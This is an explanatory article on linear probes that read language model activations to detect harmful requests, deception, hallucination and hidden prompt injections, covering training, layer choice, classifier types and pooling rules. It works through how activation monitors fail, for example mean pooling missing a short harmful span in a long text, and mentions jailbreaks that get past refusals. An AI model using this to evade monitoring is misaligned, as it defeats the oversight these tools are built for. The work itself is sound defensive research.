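# Linear probes as a baseline for detecting behaviours in language model activations

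## What a linear probe is and why it serves as a baseline

A linear probe is a small classifier that uses the numbers inside a language model to predict a label for the text the model is processing, such as whether a request is harmful or an answer is deceptive. Researchers train the probe on labelled examples and leave the language model unchanged. The technique is old and very simple. Researchers have since built several more resource-intensive methods for reading a model's internals, and the probe serves as a baseline for checking whether each method finds anything a probe would have missed.

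### Activations and the residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each one. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In the transformer, the design used in nearly all current language models, each layer has an attention block and a feed-forward block. The attention block carries information between tokens. It computes a weight for each earlier token, multiplies that token's vector by a fixed matrix, and passes the weighted result to the current token. The feed-forward block then transforms each token's vector separately.

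Neither block overwrites the vector. Each adds its output to what is already there. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of interpretability methods, write the update from layer *l* to the next (leaving out some rescaling steps) as

x^(l+1) = x^l + attention(x^l) + feedforward(x^l + attention(x^l))

This running sum is the residual stream, and its value for one token at one layer is an activation. In Meta's Llama 3 8B, a fairly small model, each activation has 4,096 coordinates. After the last layer, the model multiplies the final activation by another matrix, the unembedding, to give every token in the vocabulary a score. It uses these scores to predict the next token.

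A probe usually attaches to the residual stream at one chosen layer. It multiplies each coordinate of the activation x by a weight, adds up the results, and adds a constant:

score = w·x + b = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d + b

The probe converts the score into a probability with the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−score)). A score of 0 becomes 0.5, a score of 2 becomes about 0.88, and a score of −2 becomes about 0.12. Training finds the w and b that give high probabilities to the positive examples and low ones to the negative examples. The vector w is a direction in the space of activations, and the score measures how far an activation lies along it. The probe is called linear because the boundary between "yes" and "no" is flat. A probe for Llama 3 8B has 4,097 parameters, compared with eight billion in the model.

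### Why a weighted sum can be enough

Transformers are deep and highly nonlinear, so it is somewhat surprising that a weighted sum of an activation's coordinates recovers anything of interest. The usual explanation is the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that models represent many concepts as directions. It goes back to 2013, when Mikolov and colleagues found that simple arithmetic on the word vectors a language model had learned could capture relations between words. In the famous example, "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen". *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) gives a simple formal version, in which each concept in the text has its own vector c_i and the activation is their sum, h = c₁ + c₂ + … + c_n. A probe whose weights point in the same direction as the vector for "this request is harmful" will return a high score whenever that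 vector is in the sum. The other concepts will barely change the score if their vectors are nearly perpendicular to it.

A space of 4,096 dimensions has room for only 4,096 mutually perpendicular directions, and a model presumably needs far more concepts than that, so the concepts' directions cannot all be exactly perpendicular. Under the superposition hypothesis, which *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) summarises, networks represent more features than they have dimensions by using overlapping directions. This overlap makes a probe noisier, because an unrelated concept that shares part of the probe's direction will shift the score.

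*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) judges the strong claim that all features are clean and universal linear directions to be almost certainly false for transformers, because some features share directions or lie on curved surfaces. The same review finds abundant evidence that some human-interpretable features are approximately linear over a useful range. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) adds that claims of linearity are only well defined for a particular model, location, feature definition and dataset. These limits matter less for a detector, because it only needs one concept to be separable at one layer of one model, and its builder can check that on examples held back from training.

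Saurez, Lee and Har (2026), in *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, give an architectural reason to expect features to be represented as directions. They note that the parts of a transformer communicate largely through fixed matrices: the one an attention block applies to the vectors it moves, and the unembedding at the end. Suppose a later part of the model needs information, through such a matrix, about whether a text concerns France. Then some fixed set of weights w must give the right reading in every context, for "I went to Paris" as well as for "I visited Marseille". Two activations that give the same reading can differ only in directions perpendicular to w. The part of the activation that carries "France" must therefore be in the same place whatever the surrounding text, and for a yes-or-no feature that place is a single direction, which is all a probe has to find. They also point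 out that the vocabulary is much larger than the number of dimensions, so tokens must share directions for the attributes they have in common.

The "Invariant Subspace Necessity" theorem proves less than its name suggests. It assumes that a linear readout can recover the feature and then derives where the feature must lie, so it cannot be used to determine whether deception, for instance, is such a feature. As Saurez and colleagues acknowledge, it also does not cover information that acts through nonlinear routes, such as the computation of which tokens attend to which.

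Their experiments are more informative. They trained a two-layer transformer on division modulo 97, with a small nonlinear network in place of its linear output. The model reached about 95% accuracy, while a linear probe on the same activations reached only about 20%, except in runs where the model arranged its numbers in a circle and the probe also succeeded. This means that a model without a linear readout can solve the task without representing the answer linearly. In full-sized models, they used the vector for a class name as a direction, with no training, to classify descriptions that never mention the name. On Llama 3 8B, this was 84% accurate across six classes of animal and 52% across six emotions, compared with 17% for guessing. Both figures are for the best single attention head (one of the parallel units in an attention block), so they are higher than a typical head would give,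 and neither is for the residual stream, where most probes are applied.

### From studying layers to detecting behaviour

The word "probe" in this sense comes from *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016), which studied what each layer of an image classifier contributes. They fitted a separate linear classifier to every layer's output, without letting any training signal flow back into the network. They compared the probes to thermometers placed at many points at once. In ResNet-50, a standard image model, a probe on the raw pixels got 99% of images wrong. The error fell with almost every deeper probe, reaching 31% after the last block.

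That result is possible because the layers make information about the original image easier to use, even though processing can never add any. Alain and Bengio illustrate this with a photograph of a lion and the same file printed as raw code. The code holds at least as much information, but only the picture would help someone recognise the lion in time to run. A linear probe therefore measures how accessible a piece of information is, and a more powerful classifier would make that measurement less clear. According to *Linear vs non linear probes for interpretability*, success with a linear probe suggests that the model represents a concept, whereas a nonlinear probe may itself be computing the concept from other features.

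High accuracy from a linear probe does not prove that the model learned the concept, let alone that it uses it. On a small network for recognising handwritten digits, Alain and Bengio found that probe error dropped from 8% to 2% across layers that had not yet been trained, because random transformations can make data easier to separate.

The same formula can serve as a detector if the image classes are replaced with a label such as "harmful request" and someone acts on the score. Alain and Bengio discarded the individual predictions and kept the error rate as a measure of the layer, whereas an operator running a detector needs the predictions. Neel Nanda, who leads the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, told the podcast 80,000 Hours in September 2025 that monitoring has to be cheap, since a monitor that doubled the cost of running Gemini would double that part of Google's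 budget. He said probes are cheap enough to run every time someone uses a model. He also said that jailbreaks (prompts worded to get past a model's refusals) often made the model comply, but its activations still carried the information that the request was harmful, and a probe could detect it.

### Counting a detector's mistakes

Suppose a probe gives four harmful requests the probabilities 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, and five harmless ones 0.7, 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05. To act on these numbers, an operator has to choose a threshold and flag every request above it. The false positive rate is the share of harmless requests flagged, and the false negative rate is the share of harmful requests missed.

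| Threshold | False positive rate | False negative rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 2 of 5 (40%) | 0 of 4 (0%) |
| 0.5 | 1 of 5 (20%) | 1 of 4 (25%) |
| 0.75 | 0 of 5 (0%) | 2 of 4 (50%) |

AUROC is the probability that a random positive example scores above a random negative one, so it summarises the ranking without fixing a threshold. This example has 4 × 5 = 20 such pairs, and the harmful request scores higher in 17 of them, so the AUROC is 0.85. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

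Researchers like AUROC because it lets them compare methods whose scores are on different scales. But it can be a misleading measure of how well a detector will work in deployment, where harmful requests are rare. If 10 requests in 100,000 are harmful, a false positive rate of 1% produces about 1,000 false alarms and at most 10 correct detections. A detector with an AUROC of 0.98 may still be unusable at a threshold that keeps false alarms to a number its operator can handle.

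### What a baseline is for

A baseline is a simple method that a more complicated one has to beat. If an elaborate technique reaches an AUROC of 0.95, but a linear probe with 4,097 parameters reaches 0.96 after a few seconds of fitting, the technique has not improved on the baseline. Researchers tend to take more care with the method they invented, but the comparison is only useful if both methods get the same training examples, the same freedom to pick a layer, and the same care over settings.

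Researchers have most often compared probes with sparse autoencoders (SAEs). An SAE is a network trained without labels to rewrite activations as a few active features, called latents, from a large dictionary. In the form that Zhang and colleagues describe, an encoder multiplies the activation by a matrix and applies a nonlinear function to get one number per latent. A decoder then tries to rebuild the activation as a weighted sum of the latents' directions. Training penalises both the reconstruction error and the total size of the latent values, and the second penalty pushes most of those values to zero. The dictionary is typically 16 to 128 times wider than the activation, or about 65,000 to 524,000 latents for Llama 3 8B. Researchers hope that this undoes superposition, so that each latent stands for one recognisable concept. They can then train a classifier, known as an SAE probe, on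 the latents instead of the raw activations. However, an SAE needs a large separate training run, usually repeated for every layer of interest, and its reconstruction is never exact.

*Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing* reports that SAEs repeatedly looked promising at first, but showed no improvement over a strong baseline once the researchers, who had hoped SAEs would win, had tried hard to find one.

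One objection is that comparing SAEs with linear probes in this way is unfair to SAEs. A commenter in the online discussion where Sam Marks of Anthropic gave his own view (below) argued that a probe trained on clean labels is close to the ideal tool for finding a concept that a human has already defined, whereas an SAE may have learned the model's own slightly different version of it. The commenter added that an SAE probe can learn only a subset of what a linear probe can. The latents do lose information, because the SAE reconstructs activations imperfectly, but the claim is not strictly right because the encoder is nonlinear. The objection is a fair reason to use SAEs for discovery, but not to use one as a detector when labels exist.

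### Whether probing counts as interpretability

People disagree about whether a probe outperforming an SAE counts against SAEs or against interpretability more broadly. Marks argues that in almost every such comparison the probe is not an interpretability method in the relevant sense. If researchers use the probe only as a classifier and never examine its direction w, they have fitted a standard statistical tool to convenient data without understanding anything about the model. On this view, the result counts against interpretability as a whole, because understanding the model turned out to be unnecessary for another task. Marks makes an exception for probes that researchers use to uncover spurious correlations in a dataset. That use is arguably interpretability, so a probe that matches an SAE there mostly shifts credit from SAEs to another interpretability technique.

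The contrary view is that probes belong to mechanistic interpretability because they read a model's internals. Nanda defined the field for 80,000 Hours as "using the internals of a model to understand it" and listed probes among its techniques that need few resources, while granting that they long predate the field and treat detection as a data science problem. Zhang and colleagues also classify probing as mechanistic interpretability, as a way of locating where a model holds information. On this view, a probe that beats an SAE is a success for reading internals and a failure for SAEs in particular. Nanda argued roughly this in reply to Marks, saying that if probes can detect harmful intent and SAEs do much worse, then either harmful intent is not a real concept inside the model or the SAEs are bad at finding it.

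Oddly, under Marks's criterion, the same w and b can count as interpretability in one use and not in another. Alain and Bengio's probes qualify because they were used to learn about layers, while a production filter with identical weights does not. That seems about right if "interpretability" means that somebody ends up understanding something. The evidence needed is the same under either definition. Probes and SAEs both read activations, so comparing them cannot show whether access to activations was useful. Showing that requires comparing the probe with a baseline that reads only the text.

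## Training a probe: labels, layer and type of classifier

A tuned logistic regression can score more than 0.1 AUROC higher than a probe made by subtracting one class's mean activation from the other's, even when both use the same activations and labels. An elaborate method could therefore beat the difference-of-means probe and still score below the logistic regression.

### From labelled texts to a test score

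Training starts with a set of texts, each with a yes-or-no label. For *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) assembled 113 such sets and used up to 1,024 training examples from each. The labels included whether a headline ran on the front page and whether one sentence follows logically from another. Where possible, it helps to collect texts in pairs that differ only in the behaviour of interest, such as an honest and a dishonest answer to the same question. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that whatever the paired texts share then cancels when the average activation for one label is subtracted from the average for the other.

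The researcher next runs the model on every text and saves the activation at one layer and one token. Kantamneni and colleagues used the last token, because attention can bring information from the whole text into its activation. (The next section covers using the other tokens.) Before fitting w and b, many researchers standardise the activations, which means shifting and rescaling each coordinate to have mean 0 and variance 1 on the training set.

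High accuracy on the training examples is weak evidence that a probe detects the behaviour, because a probe with 4,097 parameters can generally classify 4,097 examples perfectly even if the labels are random. Lee, Seo and Lim (2026) used random labels as a control in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, and the probes trained on them scored 0.500 on held-out examples.

The researcher chooses the layer, the type of classifier and its settings on separate validation data. Kantamneni and colleagues chose the validation method based on the number of examples. With more than 128, they trained on 80% and validated on the remaining 20%. With 13 to 128, they used six-fold cross-validation, which means they split the data into six parts, trained on five and validated on the sixth, and repeated this until they had validated on every part. With 4 to 12, they held out two examples at a time, and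 with three or fewer, they had to use the training examples themselves to choose.

The last step is to score the finished probe once on test data that played no part in any of these choices. Related texts need to stay together in either the training data or the test data. In *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*, a study from OpenAI, Tillman and Mossing (2025) sampled five answers to each factual question and made sure that no question appeared in both sets, since a probe could otherwise score well by recognising the question. Picking the best layer on the test data also inflates the result. *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (2026), which probes for malicious instructions hidden in material that an AI agent reads, acknowledges that it picked the layer this way. It describes its best-layer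 scores as the strongest signal available and recommends picking the layer on a small separate set of labelled examples.

### Three ways to find the direction

Let μ₊ and μ₋ be the average activations of the positive and negative examples. Difference-in-means uses nothing else:

w = μ₊ − μ₋

The covariance-corrected direction also takes account of how much activations vary within each class:

w = Σ⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋)

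Here Σ is the covariance matrix, a square table with the variance of each coordinate on its diagonal and the covariance of each pair of coordinates elsewhere. Multiplying by its inverse reduces the weight on directions that vary a lot for reasons unrelated to the label. This method is called linear discriminant analysis.

Logistic regression instead searches for the w and b that minimise

Σᵢ log(1 + e^(−yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b))) + (λ/2)‖w‖²

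where yᵢ is +1 for a positive example and −1 for a negative one, and the first Σ is an ordinary sum over examples. Each term in the sum is large when the probe is confidently wrong about that example. The L2 penalty at the end, λ/2 times the sum of the squared weights, discourages large weights. Software often asks for C = 1/λ, so a small C means a strong penalty.

A two-dimensional example shows what the correction does. Suppose the class means differ by (2, 2), the coordinates are independent and normally distributed within each class, and their variances are 1 and 9. For normally distributed scores,

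AUROC = Φ(gap / (√2 × spread))

where the gap is the distance between the average scores of the two classes, the spread is the standard deviation of the score within a class, and Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution below z.

- Difference-in-means has weights (2, 2). The gap is 2×2 + 2×2 = 8 and the variance of the score is 4×1 + 4×9 = 40, so the spread is 6.32 and the AUROC is Φ(0.89), or about 0.81.
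- The corrected direction has weights (2/1, 2/9). The gap is 4.44 and the variance of the score is also 4.44, so the spread is 2.11 and the AUROC is Φ(1.49), or about 0.93.

Using the first coordinate alone would give 0.92. The second coordinate is slightly informative, but difference-in-means weights it so heavily that its noise outweighs the information it adds.

*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) notes that when both classes are normally distributed with the same covariance, no other score can do better than the corrected direction, and logistic regression with unlimited data would arrive at the same direction. In practice, the two methods also give nearly the same direction on balanced datasets. When *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity* (2026) substituted one for the other in its main analysis, the quality of the fit changed by less than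 1%.

### Why the cruder estimate can win

The covariance matrix Σ has to be estimated from the same examples as the class means. For Llama 3 8B, each class mean has 4,096 numbers to estimate, while Σ has about 8.4 million. If there are fewer examples than dimensions, the estimated matrix has no inverse. If there are only slightly more, some directions appear by chance to barely vary, and the inverse gives them very large weights.

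Suppose the example above has a third coordinate with a true variance of 1 and no relation to the label. In a small sample, its measured variance happens to be 0.01 and the difference between its means 0.1. The corrected direction gives it a weight of 0.1/0.01 = 10, five times the weight on the most informative coordinate, and its AUROC on new data drops from 0.93 to 0.62. Difference-in-means gives the coordinate a weight of 0.1, and its AUROC stays at 0.81.

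*Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (2026) finds this failure in simulations when the number of examples is close to the number of dimensions. In *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, Bhandari, M R and colleagues (2026) calculate the likely size of the error. If every true variance were 1, the variances estimated from 20,000 examples in 3,072 dimensions would range from 0.37 to 1.94, depending on the direction. With their full training set of 1.22 million examples, the estimates would fall between 0.90 and 1.10. On Llama 3.2 3B, using the full set instead of the 20,000 examples raised the corrected direction's AUROC from 0.557 to 0.610.

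The usual remedy is shrinkage, which pulls the estimated covariance towards a simpler matrix. One version adds a constant to every variance before inverting:

w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋)

Setting λ to 0 gives the corrected direction, and a very large λ gives difference-in-means up to scale. In the two-coordinate example, λ = 5 gives weights in the ratio 7 to 3 and an AUROC of 0.89. The L2 penalty in logistic regression has a similar effect, because a direction gets a large weight only if enough examples support it.

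Lee and colleagues measured how much these choices matter. They gave three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters factual and hallucinated responses from three existing datasets, probed the last token at the best layer, and averaged the results:

| Linear classifier | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Difference-in-means | 0.834 |
| Corrected direction with shrinkage | 0.920 |
| Logistic regression, no penalty | 0.928 |
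| Logistic regression, L2 penalty | 0.952 |

The four linear probes differ by up to 0.118 AUROC. When Lee and colleagues removed the difference-in-means direction from the activations, AUROC fell to 0.499, so the signal depends on that direction, although a probe that uses the direction alone does not capture the signal fully. Rescaling the activations by the inverse square root of the covariance before fitting the penalised regression lowered its AUROC from 0.952 to 0.790, presumably because this amplified low-variance noise, as in the three-coordinate example.

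This ranking does not hold everywhere. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) proposed difference-in-means under the name "mass-mean probing" and found it about as accurate as logistic regression on true and false statements. It does better at detecting concepts on AxBench, a benchmark covered in a later section. Marks and Tegmark also preferred it because, if the direction for truth overlaps with that of an unrelated feature, logistic regression tilts away from truth to cancel out the interference. That is sensible for a detector, but it makes the probe a poorer guide to which direction the model itself uses. In their experiments, difference-in-means directions had more influence on the model's outputs.

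### Directions found without labels

Labels are often the hardest part of the training data to obtain, and principal component analysis (PCA) does not need them. It finds the direction along which activations vary most. This works if the behaviour of interest is the main difference between the texts, but it seldom is. In the two-coordinate example with equal numbers of positives and negatives, the first principal component puts about eight times as much weight on the noisy coordinate as on the informative one, and its AUROC is 0.70. In the activations that Lee and colleagues studied, the difference between the class means accounted for under 3% of the total variance.

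Linear artificial tomography, which Zou and colleagues introduced in 2023, tries to make the concept stand out in the activations before looking for its direction. Tillman and Mossing tested a version on a GPT-4o model. They put each passage into a prompt asking whether it contained a concept such as violence, and saved the last token's activation. They then took the difference between the activations of every pair of examples, computed the first principal component of these differences, and scored new passages by projecting their activations onto it. They used labels only to decide which end of the direction meant "yes". The differences between all pairs have essentially the same principal components as the original activations, so any advantage over ordinary PCA must come mostly from the prompt.

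The method was sometimes competitive with supervised probes trained on few labels, but its performance levelled off below that of the model's own yes-or-no answers to the same prompts. Since the method has to prompt the model anyway, there was little reason to use it. Restricting the pairs to examples with opposite labels brought little or no improvement.

Contrast-consistent search needs no labels. It appends "True" and "False" to each statement and looks for a direction along which the two versions get opposite scores. It scored only 0.537 on average in the comparison by Lee and colleagues. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) reports 0.478 to 0.580 on base models (models without chat training) and does not treat it as a substitute for supervised probes. Training on even a few labels seems to work better than a more sophisticated method that uses none.

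### How much the layer matters

Probes usually work best on middle to late layers. Tillman and Mossing got their best results about 75% of the way through GPT-4o. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) fitted probes for truth to every layer of seven Qwen2.5 models, using 100,000 labels. In every model, the best layer was between 64% and 80% of the way through. Probes on the first layer did little better than guessing. Probes on the final layers also did worse than those on the best layer, perhaps because the final layers are mainly preparing the prediction of the next token.

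Other studies find a much wider range. In *Detection Without Correction* (2026), which probes for hallucination, the best layer was at 9% of depth in GPT-2 Small, 25% in Pythia-6.9B and 85% in Qwen2.5-7B. In the study of hidden instructions mentioned above, probes worked well across a broad range of layers in some of the eight models, but only in a narrow band in others. It is therefore reasonable to start from a rule of thumb, but still worth searching other layers.

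How much a poor choice of layer hurts performance also varies. For Lee and colleagues, logistic regression scored 0.918 on the last layer, 0.941 on the middle layer and 0.952 on the best one. Averaging the predictions of probes on five good layers gave 0.954, which is hardly better but removes the need to pick a single layer. In the Qwen2.5 models, using the best layer instead of the last reduced the probe's error by 0.084 at 0.5 billion parameters but only 0.018 at 72 billion. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* compared the final layer of nine models with layers at 50% and 75% of depth. Only one of its twelve comparisons showed a clear difference, a gain of 0.024 at half depth.

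### Penalty, number of examples and random seed

The strength of the penalty gets less attention than the layer, but it can matter more. On chat-trained models, Lee and colleagues raised logistic regression from 0.935 to 0.957 at the best layer by lowering C from 1, the scikit-learn default, to 0.001. That is twice what they gained by moving from the middle layer to the best one. Tillman and Mossing also settled on 0.001. The right value depends on the scale of the activations and the number of examples, so a value that worked in one study may not suit another. Kantamneni and colleagues tried ten values of C between 0.00001 and 100,000 for each dataset. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026), which predicts from a prompt's activations whether the model will succeed at a task, used five-fold cross-validation to choose the layer, penalty and token position together.

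The number of examples a probe needs depends on the estimator. Lee and colleagues found that partial least squares performed better than penalised logistic regression fitted to all activation dimensions when there were 200 or fewer examples, but logistic regression was better with 500 or more. Partial least squares uses the labels to compress activations to a few dimensions (three in this case), the first of which is the difference-in-means direction.

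For rare behaviours, usually only positive examples are scarce. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, trained probes on one to ten positives and either an equal number of negatives or all the negatives they had. They had 1,750 negatives for spam detection and 340 for honesty detection. Using all the negatives raised the average AUROC of the five best probes by 0.045 for spam and 0.055 for honesty. With 50 to 150 positives, the gains fell to 0.000 and 0.007.

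They also had GPT-4o mini write additional spam. Doubling the positives this way added 0.026, about as much as doubling the real ones. Performance fell at ten or twenty times the original number, apparently because the probes started to pick up the style of the generated text. Spam is an easy concept for a modern model, as they acknowledge, so ten examples of subtle deception might be much less useful.

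The random seed is a minor issue for linear probes. Penalised logistic regression has a single best solution wherever training starts, so the seed only affects which examples land in which split. In *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), the standard deviation of probe AUROC across seeds was below 0.02 for ten of eleven models. With variation on that scale, a difference of 0.01 between two methods on a single split is still only weak evidence that one is better.

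Nonlinear probes can reach different solutions depending on where training starts. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained each of their designs for detecting cyberattack requests with 100 seeds and kept the seed that did best on validation data. Compared with taking a middling seed, this reduced the weighted test error by 0.008 on average, and by 0.003 for the median design. Replacing the plain linear probe with the best design reduced the error from 0.064 to 0.025, although the designs differ largely in how they combine tokens, not only in whether they are linear.

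### When a line is not enough

A linear probe cannot learn some patterns. In one example, the positive examples form clusters at (1, 1) and (−1, −1) and the negative examples form clusters at (1, −1) and (−1, 1), so the label is positive when the signs agree. The linear scores w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b at the two positive clusters add up to 2b, and so do the scores at the two negative clusters. Scoring both positive clusters above zero and both negative clusters below zero would require b to be both above and below zero, so a linear probe can get at most three of the four clusters right. Its AUROC is 0.5 whatever the weights. Difference-in-means gives no direction, because both classes have their mean at (0, 0). The product x₁x₂ separates the classes, because it is 1 at both positive clusters and −1 at both negative ones.

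A nonlinear probe can learn a product like this. The most common choice is a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small neural network that alternates weighted sums with a simple nonlinear function. Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Probes*, propose a polynomial classifier instead, which adds powers of further weighted sums to the ordinary linear score:

score = b + w·x + Σₖ Σᵣ λₖᵣ(uₖᵣ·x)^k, for k from 2 up to 5

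Two squared terms are enough to classify the four clusters, since x₁x₂ = ¼(x₁ + x₂)² − ¼(x₁ − x₂)². Oldfield and colleagues train the polynomial's terms one degree at a time and freeze the lower-degree terms, so removing the terms above degree one leaves the original linear probe.

The comparison used WildGuardMix, a dataset of harmful and harmless prompts with nearly 87,000 training examples. Every classifier received the same input, the average activation over the prompt's tokens. Results are given as F1 scores, which combine the share of flagged prompts that are harmful with the share of harmful prompts that are flagged. A perfect score is 100.

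| Model | Linear | MLP | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 88.03 | 88.49 | 88.86 |
| Qwen3 30B | 85.53 | 85.48 | 85.57 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 86.70 | 87.86 | 88.05 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 83.24 | 83.77 | 84.48 |

The polynomial probe beats the linear probe on every model, but by at most 1.4 points. Reported accuracy gains are as high as 10% for particular categories of harm on some models. Gains on validation data may not carry over to the test set: on Qwen3, the polynomial probe's lead fell from 1.85 points to 0.04.

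With less data, the extra flexibility of nonlinear probes tends to hurt. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) trained probes for social bias on 300 examples in 72 settings. The median MLP was 0.015 AUROC worse than the linear probe, and a support vector machine with a nonlinear kernel was 0.068 worse. The MLP beat the linear probe by more than 0.005 in only four settings, and the support vector machine never did. Kantamneni and colleagues compared logistic regression with MLPs, boosted decision trees and nearest-neighbour classifiers on up to 1,024 examples, and logistic regression was most often the best across their datasets. Lee and colleagues found that an MLP came within 0.002 of penalised logistic regression in all nine combinations of model and dataset. They suspect that many reported gains from complex probes come from comparing them with badly estimated linear probes.

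Bhandari and colleagues found that poor estimation of the covariance explains only part of an MLP's advantage over linear probes. They had three small models answer trivia questions, appended the word "True" or "False" to each answer, and labelled the result positive if the word correctly described the answer. The MLP scored 0.69 to 0.76 and the best linear probe 0.61 to 0.71, a gap of 0.05 to 0.10 depending on the model. For two of the models, they had at first fitted the covariance-corrected direction to only 20,000 examples. Using the full training set closed 41% and 25% of the gap, and shrinkage made almost no further difference.

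However, their labels have the same structure as the four clusters, with the correctness of the answer on one axis and the appended word on the other. If a model represented these two facts separately and never combined them, a linear probe would score 0.5, but an MLP could combine them itself. The MLP's lead is therefore weak evidence that the model represents correctness itself nonlinearly. Bhandari and colleagues designed the labels so that a cue such as answer length would be useless on its own, but an MLP can make the cue useful again by combining it with the appended word, and they don't rule out that this happened.

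## From token scores to a verdict on a whole text

A probe can score every token in a text, but a detector's operator usually needs one decision about a whole request or conversation. Pooling is the rule that turns the token scores into that decision. The choice of rule often makes only a modest difference on short texts, but on very long texts the wrong rule can make an otherwise good probe miss almost every attack or flag most harmless texts.

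### Fixed rules

Let s_t = w·x_t + b be the probe's score at token t, and let T be the number of tokens. Five fixed rules are common:

- Last token: s_T
- Mean: (s₁ + s₂ + … + s_T)/T
- Maximum: the largest s_t
- Exponential moving average (EMA): the largest e_t, where e_t = αs_t + (1 − α)e_(t−1)
- Maximum of rolling means: the largest average of k consecutive scores

Suppose a text has 1,000 tokens. Ten consecutive tokens near the middle contain a harmful request and score +5 each, and the other 990 score −1 each. A second text is harmless, but one stray token scores +5 and the other 999 score −1 each. The detector flags a text if its pooled score is above zero.

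| Rule | Ten harmful tokens | One stray token |
|---|---|---|
| Last token | −1 | −1 |
| Mean | −0.94 | −0.99 |
| Maximum | 5 | 5 |
| EMA, α = 0.5 | 4.99 | 2 |
| Maximum of rolling means, k = 10 | 5 | −0.4 |

The mean misses the attack because the text's average score is (10 × 5 − 990 × 1)/1,000 = −0.94. A lower threshold would not help much, since the averages of ordinary harmless texts probably differ by more than 0.05. The maximum catches the attack but also flags the stray token. Only the rolling mean classifies both texts correctly, and its result depends on the window length. The attack scores 0.5 with a window of 40 tokens, but below zero with any window longer than 60.

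Probing only the last token fails here because the example assumes that attention has not carried the harmful content to the end of the text. Training favours carrying it there only if that helps the model predict what comes next.

For a linear probe, averaging the token scores gives the same result as scoring the average activation, so researchers can train on one stored vector per text. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* scores each token before averaging, and these separate scores also show which words raised the average.

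### Which fixed rule works best

McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, trained probes on Llama 3.3 70B to recognise conversations that could lead to significant harm. They generated the training texts with GPT-4o and tested the probes on six other datasets, including medical notes and conversations with chatbots. Averaging the token scores worked almost as well as the best learned rules, while using only the last token's score worked consistently poorly. Taking the maximum score, or the maximum of rolling means, did relatively well only on a set of medical dialogues. They suggest that the stakes usually depend on context spread over the whole conversation, but may depend on particular words in the medical dialogues.

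Other datasets give different rankings. In the experiments behind EleutherAI's post *attention probes*, the mean generally beat the last token on one collection of datasets and generally lost to it on another. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) found that probes detected environmental content best with the last token, and social and governance content best with the maximum. It therefore makes sense to choose the pooling rule, like the layer, on validation data.

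The rule used in training should also match the rule used in deployment. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* used directions fitted to last-token activations to score every token, then kept the highest score. This did worse than scoring only the last token in all six combinations of concept and model, lowering AUROC by up to 0.10 for truthfulness. Activations at other tokens can have different means and covariances, so a direction that separates the classes at the last token may not separate them elsewhere. Taking the maximum may still work for a probe trained on every token.

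### Smoothing the scores

*Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, an Anthropic study by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, used the EMA to handle long prompts with only a small amount of dangerous content. They trained the probe on average activations, as for mean pooling. To score a new prompt, they converted each token's score to a probability, applied the EMA with α = 0.5 and took its maximum. On prompts seeking information about biological weapons, the mean probe did worse than the smallest dedicated classifier they trained for comparison, while the EMA probe beat the two smallest.

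With α = 0.5, half of the EMA comes from the current token's score, so one stray token can still trigger a detection. With α = 0.1, the stray token in the example raises the EMA only to −0.4, while the ten harmful tokens raise it to 2.9. However, the EMA reacts more slowly with the smaller α and could miss a passage of only one or two tokens.

Scoring an answer while the model is writing it adds another difficulty, because the training labels apply to whole conversations. If two conversations have the same harmless opening and only one later turns harmful, a training loss that counts every token equally pushes the probe towards a probability of 0.5 throughout the opening. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), a later study from Anthropic, avoids this by averaging scores over 16 tokens and weighting each position's loss in proportion to e^(z/τ), where z is the averaged score and τ is a constant.

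With τ = 1, a position scoring +3 counts about 400 times as much as one scoring −3, so the harmless opening of a harmful conversation barely affects training. In a conversation labelled harmless, a confident false alarm gets a large weight and a large penalty. Smoothing and weighting each reduced the share of attacks that got through, and combining them worked best. In use, the probe replaces the 16-token window with an EMA, which stores only one number between tokens.

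He, Sel and colleagues (2026), in *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, found that probes of this kind still flagged harmless discussions containing sensitive technical terms, even though the training data included many such discussions. They blamed the weighting, which lets a few high-scoring positions dominate. Their alternative averages the scores of the eight highest-scoring 16-token windows. During training, it also penalises uneven scores on harmless texts. At a false positive rate of 1%, they report catching 35.55% more harmful conversations than strong baselines that also score text as it arrives.

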